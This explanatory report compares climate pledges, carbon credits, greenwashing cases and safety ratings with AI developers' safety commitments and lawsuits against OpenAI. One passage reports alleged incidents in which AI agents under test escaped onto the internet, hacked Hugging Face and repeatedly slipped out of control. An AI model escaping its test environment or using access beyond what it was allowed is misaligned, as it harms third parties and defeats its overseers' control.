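Companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those acknowledged the miss. The media covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, no worsening of media sentiment, no rise in environmental proposals from shareholders and, generally, no drop in environmental ratings. They also tested whether investors had already reacted to earlier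 progress reports or had excused companies with ambitious targets, but neither explained the lack of reaction.

Announcing a target, by contrast, brought better media sentiment and higher environmental ratings, but no significant gain in share price. In the earlier example of a $10 million safety measure, this would be like a company getting the reward for a safety label when it promises the measure, and keeping the reward whether or not it ever pays for the measure.

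The three companies whose missed targets made the news had all disclosed the failure in their own reports. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, because other news may have moved the shares. But if journalists learn of failures only from companies that disclose them, those companies get the bad publicity, and others have a reason to stop reporting on their targets.

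Outside attention seems to help. Companies that received more coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and dropped them less often, as did companies in countries with a freer press. Mandatory environmental disclosure, however, was associated with more dropped targets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it, or that companies without disclosure requirements may report success too easily.

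### Do validated targets work better?

The best argument for voluntary targets applies to those that an outside body has checked. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) validates a company's target if the planned cuts are in line with the Paris Agreement's goals for limiting warming. *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) used a global panel of companies and concluded that adopting such a target speeds up emission cuts. *The role of science-based targets on carbon mitigation* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) also found significant cuts, but only several years after companies adopted their targets.

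In a Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) survey reported by ESG Dive, 86% of 171 companies with validated targets said that having a target had helped them cut emissions faster. This is weak evidence, because the SBTi was asking its own participants about their own decision. However, 95% also reported a better reputation, which fits the finding that companies benefit from announcing targets.

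Companies that set targets may perform better because better companies choose to set them. A company that has already ordered electric furnaces, for example, can easily promise and meet a validated target. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with 2020 targets had higher market values and better environmental performance than other companies that answered the CDP survey. Coqueret and colleagues, among others, try to separate the effect of the target from the kind of company that adopts it, but they can't observe what managers were already planning.

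Li, Peng and Zhang found a delay of several years before the cuts, which suggests that some companies made new investments because of their targets. If the targets had merely announced investments already under way, the cuts should have come quickly. But a longer delay also leaves more time for energy prices or new laws to change what companies do. Validation probably helps some companies cut faster, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

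NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account* argues that many validated targets are not compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that the system rewards ambition over action. A target based only on a company's own emissions can also penalise a company whose products cut emissions elsewhere. For example, a new heat pump maker will emit more as it grows, even if every pump replaces a gas boiler. Yann Robiou du Pont, quoted in Imperial College London's *Voluntary corporate emissions targets not enough to create real climate action*, says that judging emerging green companies only by their emission cuts may not be meaningful.

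### The banks that promised net zero

Banks emit little themselves, so their net-zero promises concern the companies they lend to. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, had unusually strict rules for a voluntary scheme. Members had 18 months to set their first targets for particular industries, such as steel or oil and gas, and three years to cover most of nine high-emitting industries. They had to report their progress and obtain outside validation within four years.

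Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested whether the promises changed lending, using the European Central Bank's confidential records of loans to companies in the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined the alliance. Their assets averaged €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the rest, and before the alliance existed they had put a larger share of their lending into mining, which includes coal, oil and gas. Responsible Care had likewise attracted companies with more pollution to reduce.

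The researchers needed to separate the effect of joining from changes that would have happened anyway. They compared the change in a member's lending to the industries it had targeted with the change in its other lending, then subtracted the same difference for banks outside the alliance. For example, if members and non-members both cut lending to steelmakers by 5% and kept their other lending steady, the estimated effect would be zero. In a stricter test, they compared members' and non-members' lending to the same company, so that the company's own demand for credit could not distort the result.

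Members did not pull back from the industries they had targeted any more than other banks did. The estimates rule out an effect larger than 2.6%, with 95% confidence. Members also didn't charge those industries higher interest rates or finance more renewable power projects than other banks. In an earlier version of the study, Sastry and colleagues reported that members had reduced credit to their targeted sectors. The alliance could have presented this as a success, but banks without a commitment had done the same.

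Sastry and colleagues also found that companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set a validated climate target after their bank joined, and did not cut their emissions more. This is evidence against the argument, often made by banks, that they can do more good by keeping a polluting customer and pressing it to change. The emissions data came from the European Union's compulsory carbon market, which requires verified figures, so companies could not understate their emissions. Meanwhile, the members' environmental ratings rose by 0.77 points on a ten-point scale after they joined.

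The study's main limitation is that it came too early to show what banks would do by 2030, the date of their first targets. Most members joined in 2021, and the study appeared in April 2024. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) reported more favourable results, drawing on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had stronger green lending practices, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. Those results may partly reflect which banks chose to sign, and the measure of lending practices relies on what executives told interviewers. Still, a pledge could matter more in countries where banks face fewer climate rules.

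The Net-Zero Banking Alliance did not last long enough to settle the question. In June 2024 Republicans in the US House of Representatives attacked what they called "decarbonization collusion", and by the end of the year four large American banks, including Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, had announced that they were leaving, according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*. The alliance loosened its guidance in April 2025 to try to keep its remaining members, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) notes. On 3 October 2025 it announced that its members had voted to close it, effective immediately. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) links the departures to allegations from some US lawmakers that membership broke antitrust law. AI developers run the same antitrust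 risk if they agree to slow down together.

Nearly all the banks that left appeared at first to keep their own net-zero pledges. A year later, Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reported that leading banks were weakening or, in some cases, withdrawing such commitments. The asset managers' sister alliance survived by relaxing its membership rules. In October 2025 it stopped requiring members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). If Sastry and colleagues are right, the banking alliance's collapse probably had little effect on lending. But it also shows that a joint pledge can expose its members to political and legal attacks even when keeping it requires almost nothing of them.

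### What a carbon credit claims

Companies that don't want to cut all their own emissions can buy carbon credits. Each credit certifies that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases. The project's developer estimates the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project, and subtracts the actual emissions and any that the project has pushed elsewhere. An approved auditor checks the work, and a registry issues one credit for each tonne that remains.

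Developers earn more if the baseline is high, and buyers looking for cheap credits have little reason to object. Developers can often choose among several methods and data sources, which makes a high baseline easier to justify.

When a baseline is set at a regional average, forest owners can earn credits without storing any additional carbon, even if all the data are accurate. Suppose half the forests in a region store 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and the other half store 400 because their owners log less. The crediting rules set the baseline at the average of 300. The owner of 10,000 hectares of the fuller forest can enrol, change nothing, and receive credits for 100 tonnes per hectare, or 1 million credits. An owner who changes how a sparser forest is logged, and so increases its storage from 200 tonnes per hectare to 250, earns nothing because the forest is still below the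 average. The scheme therefore attracts the owners who have least to change.

Suppose a company buys those million credits and drops a plan to cut 200,000 tonnes of its own emissions. It reports emissions a million tonnes lower after offsets, but emits 200,000 tonnes more than it would have without the credits. The company may face legal action if it advertises itself as carbon neutral, but that would not remove the extra emissions from the atmosphere.

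*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 90 forest projects in the United States. The study found that owners of enrolled land had been harvesting less than average for decades before they joined. It also found no significant overall change in how much carbon the forests held over the projects' first five years, compared with similar land outside the scheme.

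### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Each study compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land or households outside the project. The projects and methods covered accounted for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued by the main international and independent schemes. About 812 million of these credits, equivalent to more than Germany's annual emissions, probably did not represent real reductions, which leaves roughly 16% that did.

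| Type of project | What the credits paid for | Share likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | Wind farms to replace fossil-fuelled electricity | No significant effect |
| US forest management | Less logging, or later logging | No significant effect |
| Cookstoves | Stoves that burn less fuel, for poorer households | 11% |
| SF₆ destruction | Destroying an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
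| Avoided deforestation | Protecting forest from clearance | 25% |
| HFC-23 destruction | Destroying a waste gas from making a refrigerant | 68% |

Wind farms earn most of their money from electricity, so credits rarely decide whether a bank will finance one. In India, developers built some wind farms without credits on sites that were less windy and farther from the grid than those of farms that received credits. The better sites would presumably have attracted investors anyway. With cookstoves, the problem is often how households use them. In an Indian trial that gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households at random, 40% of recipients kept using their old stove as well, and the researchers found no significant drop in firewood use.

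The 16% is a rough estimate. It may be too low, because Probst and colleagues counted a project type as zero if the studies found no statistically significant reduction, and those studies could have missed a small real effect. But several of the underlying studies examined only one source of error, so unmeasured faults in the projects could make the estimate too high. It is also weak evidence about project types that no suitable study had covered, such as landfill gas. Still, the true figure would have to be much higher than 16% for most of these credits to be sound.

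Auditors had checked these projects. An audit can confirm that a developer followed the approved method, but if the method allows a bad baseline, a project that uses one will pass. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar weakness, because auditors examined a company's management system and not its emissions.

Malte Toetzke, one of the study's co-authors, still sees a use for credits. In a statement from his university, TUM (2024), he proposes limiting them to climate projects that would otherwise be hard to finance. Fewer projects would then qualify and credits would cost more, which would give companies a stronger reason to cut their own emissions first.

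## Greenwashing enforcement and the policing of AI claims

Most countries forbid businesses to mislead customers or investors, even in statements they were not required to make. A company that voluntarily buys doubtful carbon credits and then advertises itself as carbon neutral can therefore break the law. Regulators have tested these laws mainly on greenwashing, which means presenting a product or company as better for the environment than it is. In the United States, regulators and state attorneys general now apply the same kind of law to AI, including developers' claims about safety.

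### What an enforcer has to show

The details vary by country, but the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement on deception lists the usual elements of deception. The company must have made a claim, or left something out in a way that creates a false impression. The enforcer must show how a consumer acting reasonably would understand it, that this understanding is likely to be wrong, and that the point is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It can also challenge a factual claim that nobody has shown to be false, if the company had no reasonable evidence for it at the time.

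Much of the argument over green claims is about what buyers take them to mean. In August 2025 a Frankfurt court barred Apple from advertising a watch as "CO2-neutral" in Germany. Apple relied partly on eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay to offset emissions, but the leases on three-quarters of the land were due to expire in 2029. The court reasoned that buyers would expect the offset to last until about 2050. Apple's credits may have been genuine at the time, but the leases did not secure the offset for that long.

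Vague claims are hard to challenge because they have no agreed meaning that could be false. American courts generally do not hold companies liable for "puffery", meaning boasts that no sensible buyer relies on. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, whereas "we tested this model for six weeks" is not.

Promises raise a different problem, because a company that breaks one did not necessarily lie when it made it. An enforcer usually has to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or had no reasonable grounds for expecting to, and the evidence for that is in the company's own files. Australian law makes the enforcer's task easier by requiring the company to produce some evidence that it had reasonable grounds.

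New York's attorney general challenged such a promise in 2024 by suing the American arm of JBS, the world's largest meat producer. The suit alleged that JBS had promised net zero by 2040 with no workable plan and while intending to produce more meat. The company settled in November 2025 for $1.1 million and agreed to call net zero a goal instead of a pledge. The settlement gave consumers a more accurate description but did not require JBS to cut its emissions. Anthropic has softened its safety promises in a similar way without being sued.

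### DWS, Vanguard and Mercer

DWS, a German fund manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, paid penalties in two countries over much the same marketing. Its American arm had presented itself as a leader in ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance factors into account, and told clients it followed specific policies for doing so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the American arm had failed to carry out parts of those policies from August 2018 until late 2021. In September 2023 it agreed to pay $19 million over the ESG claims, without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 Frankfurt prosecutors fined the German parent, DWS, €25 million. They objected to statements such as the claim that ESG was an integral part of its "DNA". They could compare even this claim, which sounds like puffery, with what employees did, because they had searched the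 company's offices and its former head of sustainability had publicly contradicted its marketing.

The two penalties together came to less than 2% of DWS's annual revenue. Investors had already lost more in August 2021, when news of the American investigation broke and the company's shares fell by more than a tenth in a day. Jiang and colleagues found no such reaction when companies missed their emissions targets, perhaps because investors put a missed target down to bad luck or weak effort, but take an investigation as a sign that the company's other statements may be false too.

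The two Australian cases were simpler because the companies had said what their funds would exclude, and anyone with a list of holdings could check those claims. Mercer, a pension provider, marketed seven "Sustainable Plus" options to members who were "deeply committed to sustainability", and said the options excluded companies involved in carbon-intensive fossil fuels, alcohol and gambling. The options held shares in 15 fossil-fuel companies, 15 alcohol producers and 19 gambling companies. In August 2024 the Federal Court ordered Mercer to pay A$11.3 million.

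The following month the same court fined Vanguard, one of the world's largest fund managers, A$12.9 million over an "ethically conscious" bond fund. Vanguard had said it screened the bonds' issuers against ethical criteria, but nobody had researched or screened about 74% of the fund by market value. Vanguard found the problem itself and reported it to the regulator. Neither case required the court to decide how ethical a fund ought to be.

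### The rules on green claims in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in turning vague green claims into testable ones. Member states must apply its 2024 directive on empowering consumers for the green transition from 27 September 2026. The directive bans general claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims that a product is carbon neutral on the basis of purchased offsets, and sustainability labels backed by neither a public authority nor a proper certification scheme.

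The directive also requires a company that advertises its future environmental performance to have clear, public and verifiable commitments, a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets and dates, and regular checks by an independent expert who publishes the findings. A company can still choose to promise nothing, but if it advertises a promise without such a plan, an enforcer no longer has to guess what it intended, because the missing plan is enough to show a breach. None of the AI pledges of 2023 to 2026 met all these conditions.

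A second proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to have many environmental claims verified before using them. Negotiations stopped in June 2025, when the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, citing the burden on very small businesses. Without it, authorities mostly check claims after consumers have seen them.

Canada tightened its greenwashing law and then partly loosened it. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Competition Act to require adequate testing behind claims about a product's environmental benefits. Claims about the environmental benefits of a whole business needed evidence gathered by an "internationally recognized methodology". The law did not define that phrase, and businesses complained that they could not tell which methods counted. Penalties could reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and from June 2025 private groups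 could ask for permission to bring cases themselves. Government amendments put forward with the November 2025 budget removed the reference to international methods and the option for private groups to bring cases over these claims, but kept the requirement for adequate evidence.

### Better conduct or silence

A company that fears a penalty for a false claim can either make the claim true or stop making it. In the earlier example, adopting a safety measure leaves the developer $5 million worse off before any reward from customers. If customers would pay an extra $6 million for a product with the measure, the developer earns $1 million by adopting it and $6 million by falsely claiming to have done so. An expected penalty above $5 million would therefore lead it to adopt the measure. But if customers would pay only $4 million extra, adopting the measure loses $1 million, so a developer afraid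 to lie would neither adopt it nor claim to have done so. Enforcement therefore improves conduct only where customers already value the improvement at more than it costs the company.

Another possibility is greenhushing, in which companies keep quiet about real climate work. South Pole, a climate consultancy that also sells carbon credits, surveyed more than 1,200 large companies in a 2022 study. Nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey relied on companies' stated intentions, and fear of regulators was only one possible motive. In the United States, for example, some companies had reason to fear politicians who disliked climate targets.

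Canada's law made companies go silent faster and more visibly. The Pathways Alliance, a group of the country's largest oil sands producers, removed nearly everything from its website as the amendments became law in June 2024. In April 2025 Royal Bank of Canada dropped its goal of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the new rules. The bank also said it might not have measured some of that finance properly, so its withdrawal, at least, removed a figure that customers should not have trusted.

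DWS made a similar correction. Its 2020 annual report counted €459 billion of assets as "ESG integrated". A year later, with investigations under way, it reported €115 billion of ESG assets under a stricter definition. The label became more accurate, but the three-quarters reduction did not require DWS to sell any shares in polluting companies.

Evidence on larger numbers of companies is mixed. RepRisk, a data firm that collects public criticism of companies, recorded 12% fewer greenwashing cases in the year to June 2024, the first fall in six years, but the number of severe cases rose by about 30%. Fewer accusations could mean that companies were more honest or that they made fewer claims. More useful evidence comes from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, which set minimum standards for funds with ESG terms in their names. It reviewed almost 1,000 notices to investors from 25 large fund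 managers and found that about 64% of the funds had changed their names, mostly by removing or replacing the terms, and about 56% had changed their investment policies, with some doing both. A clear standard seems to have led some funds to improve and others to give up the label.

The loss of information matters even when the claims were inflated, because press coverage seems to help companies meet their targets and journalists can't follow unannounced targets. This harm has to be weighed against the benefit of removing false claims, but no study has yet measured both.

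### AI washing

The first cases over AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's AI, concerned ordinary sales exaggeration. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC found that it had no such system and that it kept making similar claims after admitting this to examiners in 2021. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the statement. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

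The FTC has challenged claims about how well AI products work, including some that were close to safety claims. Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, saying they would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the FTC, the scanners missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and set off alarms for laptops and water bottles. A 2024 settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but testing found it was 53% accurate on general writing. Investigators could test both companies' claims because each specified a task and a result.

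The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. A developer's first false safety claim may therefore lead to little more than legal fees and bad publicity, though the order that follows makes the voluntary statement more like a binding duty.

Campaigners have urged the commission to investigate frontier developers. *In re OpenAI* (2024), a filing by the American privacy group EPIC, asked it to investigate OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices, seek an injunction and require continuing tests and risk monitoring. The request was not backed by any finding, and the lawsuits came from the states.

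### The states against OpenAI

By June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Florida had already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's marketing with its alleged conduct. OpenAI described safety as core to its mission, told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers, and advertised it for tasks from running a farm to managing health. The advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT could be wrong. Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides and helped people plan violence, and that OpenAI knew of such dangers.

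Florida also cites OpenAI's internal decisions, alleging that the company rushed GPT-4o's testing because it had moved up the launch to beat Google by a day, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The testing arguably satisfied the vague White House pledge, but rushing it can matter under consumer law because it bears on whether OpenAI had a reasonable basis for calling the product safe.

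Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages in their complaints. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, says the core allegation is that OpenAI marketed products as safe while speeding up safety testing.

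The states want more than corrected advertisements. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a halt to tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. It also wants a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. If a court granted these orders, it would be using a law about truthful selling to impose something like the pause that developers have declined to promise. That would go far beyond the usual remedy, and no court has yet done it.

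California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its research, after AI agents the company was testing escaped onto the internet in July and hacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its internal policies. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

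California can seek $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation, so the size of the penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 incidents would cost the defendants $400,000, a trivial sum for a company worth more than $850 billion. Counting each of a million misled users would cost them $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated from the number of misleading communications about its surgical mesh.

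OpenAI denies that it is careless about safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the company's reply to the eight states, which said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lacked, but conceded that no system can be perfect. The company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version for teenagers introduced in August. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds OpenAI's figures that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. OpenAI also wants policies that cover the whole industry instead of one company.

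The usage figures do not rebut the main charge, since a product can help most teenagers and still endanger a few whose parents believed it was safe. The protections are a better defence, if they worked when OpenAI advertised them. In August, before California sued, OpenAI said it was responding to the hacking by isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the July incident had not affected its customers' data. The changes are steps towards better conduct, but an enforcer could also use them to argue that the earlier controls fell short of what OpenAI had described.

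### Which safety claims can be tested

The statements in these suits range from slogans to claims that a court could check against company records. The table sorts some of them by the evidence that would show whether they are true.

| Statement the states attribute to OpenAI | What would settle it | Can a court test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is core to its mission | No particular fact | Hardly |
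| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Error rates, if buyers took it literally | Perhaps |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | How it treats teenage users, and what parents took "safe" to mean | Partly |
| A safety team will get 20% of computing power | Records of computer use | Yes, once the terms are clear |
| Experiments run under strict control and constant oversight | Monitoring logs and security settings | Yes |

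A claim that a product is "safe" is hard to prove false because the word can mean free of danger, safer than rival products or good enough for most people. OpenAI will presumably argue that no reasonable parent expects perfection. The states can reply that a parent would at least expect to be told about serious dangers the company knew of. Failure to disclose those dangers is easier to prove than a false claim of safety, because internal messages and reports show what the company knew and when.

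Even a numerical commitment can be ambiguous. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might turn against people, and delivered 1% to 2%. But OpenAI's July 2023 announcement promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Suppose it had 100 units then and 300 a year later. If it had to provide 20 units throughout, that was 6.7% of the later total, and 1% to 2% broke the promise. If it could spread the 20 units over four years, it had to provide 5 a year, or 1.7% of the later total, and might have been on schedule. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, which makes the more generous reading less convincing, but a clearly stated denominator and yearly amount would have left less room for dispute.

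The gap between 80 incidents and 27 raises a similar question. Consumer law does not generally require companies to publish everything that goes wrong. California has a stronger case if OpenAI presented the 27 as a full account, or if leaving out the rest made its assurances about oversight misleading. California's AI safety law separately forbids some false statements about catastrophic risk.

Enforcers can check more claims in a detailed safety framework than in a slogan, so the developers that disclose most face the greatest threat of a suit. Florida, for example, alleges that OpenAI fell short of the testing that its own framework called for. The six signatories of the White House accord face this problem when they publish their roadmaps for safety controls. A roadmap with dates and measurable steps would tell the public more, but a cautious lawyer would prefer one that states only general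 aims.

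## Public scores and safety labels

The law on misleading claims gives cautious developers a reason to publish less. Public scores can counter this if withholding information lowers a developer's grade and a low grade has consequences for the developer. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have graded AI developers in the hope that companies would compete to do better. Governments and insurers had already tried this with factories, restaurants and cars, with mixed results.

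### What has to happen between a grade and a safer product

A score makes products safer only if it measures something that affects safety and people see it. Enough of them must then act on it, for instance by buying from a competitor, selling their shares or pressing for a law. The company must also respond by making its products safer, even though it may know a cheaper way to raise its score.

The developer in the earlier example loses $5 million by adopting a safety measure when no rival threatens its business. Suppose its customers bring in $40 million of profit, half of them see a safety score, and a fifth of those would leave a company with a bad grade. A good grade is then worth $4 million, which is too little to pay for the measure. If every customer saw the score, a good grade would be worth $8 million and the company would gain $3 million by adopting the measure. But if it could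 earn the same grade by spending $1 million on better documents, it would gain $7 million without making anyone safer.

### Publishing factory emissions

The law that made American factories report their toxic releases from 1987 relied on publicity rather than limits on those releases. The EPA put the reports into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution, and that the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

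Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries and disputed much of the case that publicity had worked. One objection was that earlier studies had treated each company as a separate piece of evidence, although all the companies' figures came out on the same day and any other news that day could have moved many of their shares together.

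Correlation between share prices can make a chance fall look significant. Suppose a share typically moves by 2% a day at random, and 100 companies' shares fall by 0.5% on average. If the shares move independently, the random error in that average is only 0.2%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the correlation between any two shares is just 0.1, the error rises to about 0.66%, and the fall could easily be due to chance. After correcting for this correlation, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices.

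Bui also found that refineries reduced toxic emissions largely as a by-product of complying with ordinary limits on other air pollutants. Refineries in states with extra rules on toxic chemicals were cleaner than those elsewhere. Bui thought disclosure probably contributed, but mainly because state and local governments used the figures to regulate more strictly. The study covers a single industry, and investors may have mattered more in others. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so emissions before and after the inventory began cannot be compared.

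Some of the reported reductions may also not have happened. Plants report their own releases, and when they reported large drops, EPA air monitors did not always record matching ones, although a later statistical check found no sign of widespread manipulation. Errors can make a company look worse, too. A ProPublica reporter investigated data showing dangerous emissions of cancer-causing chemicals in Portland and found that none of it was true.

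Companies can also improve their figures without reducing harm. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001), a review by one of the economists behind the 1997 study, points out that a company can leave the list of worst polluters by turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier. A company might also cut a small release of a carcinogen that the public is watching before it cuts a large release of an ozone-depleting gas. Still, many environmental managers told Cohen that they followed competitors' figures closely to see how they ranked. Rankings may therefore affect some companies even if customers never look at them.

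### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants display in their windows, where customers see them just before deciding whether to eat there. Jin and Leslie explained in Choices Magazine that until then, inspectors could not punish a restaurant for violations if it scored above 60, and only a quarter of restaurants had the equivalent of an A. Restaurants with few repeat customers, such as those in tourist areas, tended to be dirtier because they had less of a reputation to protect.

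*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores and made customers respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was one of the best-known successes of public disclosure.

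Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and new figures on illnesses that doctors must report by law. The 20% fall did not hold up. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades began, so illness there was likely to fall anyway.

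Suppose an outbreak raises admissions from 100 to 130 in both Los Angeles and the neighbouring counties, and both then return to 100. In northern California, admissions stay at 100 throughout. Admissions in Los Angeles then fall by 23% compared with the north, but not at all compared with the neighbouring counties.

The results follow this pattern. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the grades might also have affected neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak alone explains the same pattern.

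Customers and restaurants responded to the grades, but it is uncertain whether fewer people fell ill. Inspection scores might have risen because owners concentrated on what inspectors check, or because inspectors became more generous to restaurants just below an A. The fall in hospital admissions had been the best evidence that the improvement was real.

### Crash tests and a label for connected devices

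Crash-test ratings meet all four conditions better than the inventory or the restaurant grades. The tests measure what happens to a dummy in a crash, and the buyer is one of the people a safer car protects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced its first frontal crash rating in 1995. It later found that drivers of cars with the best rating were about 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst. Nearly all new models now earn the best rating in that test. The law also began to require airbags in the 1990s, so the ratings do not account for all the improvement.

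Even when a test was good, some carmakers improved little beyond what it measured. In 2012 the institute added a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned the best rating on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough to earn that rating on the passenger side too. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side. The institute started rating the passenger side in 2017, which removed the advantage of doing so.

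Governments have tried similar labels for digital products. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020 for devices such as cameras, smart locks and routers. The label has four levels. At the lowest, the manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as avoiding a default password shared by every unit. At the top two levels, an independent laboratory tests the product. The agency had labelled more than 200 products by October 2022. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise the labels.

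Singapore's cybersecurity labelling scheme is voluntary for most devices, but since 2021 Wi-Fi routers have had to meet at least its lowest level. A hijacked router can be used to attack strangers while still working well for its owner, who therefore has little reason to pay more for a secure one. A label for AI models would probably have the same weakness, since it would also rely on buyers to pay for safety that protects other people.

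### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since launching it in November 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents, but the institute also surveyed the companies about matters they rarely disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas the experts knew best. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score.

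The table compares the first edition with the two most recent ones. The last column gives the July 2026 grade for existential safety, meaning how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
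| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D− | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F | 0.33 | F |

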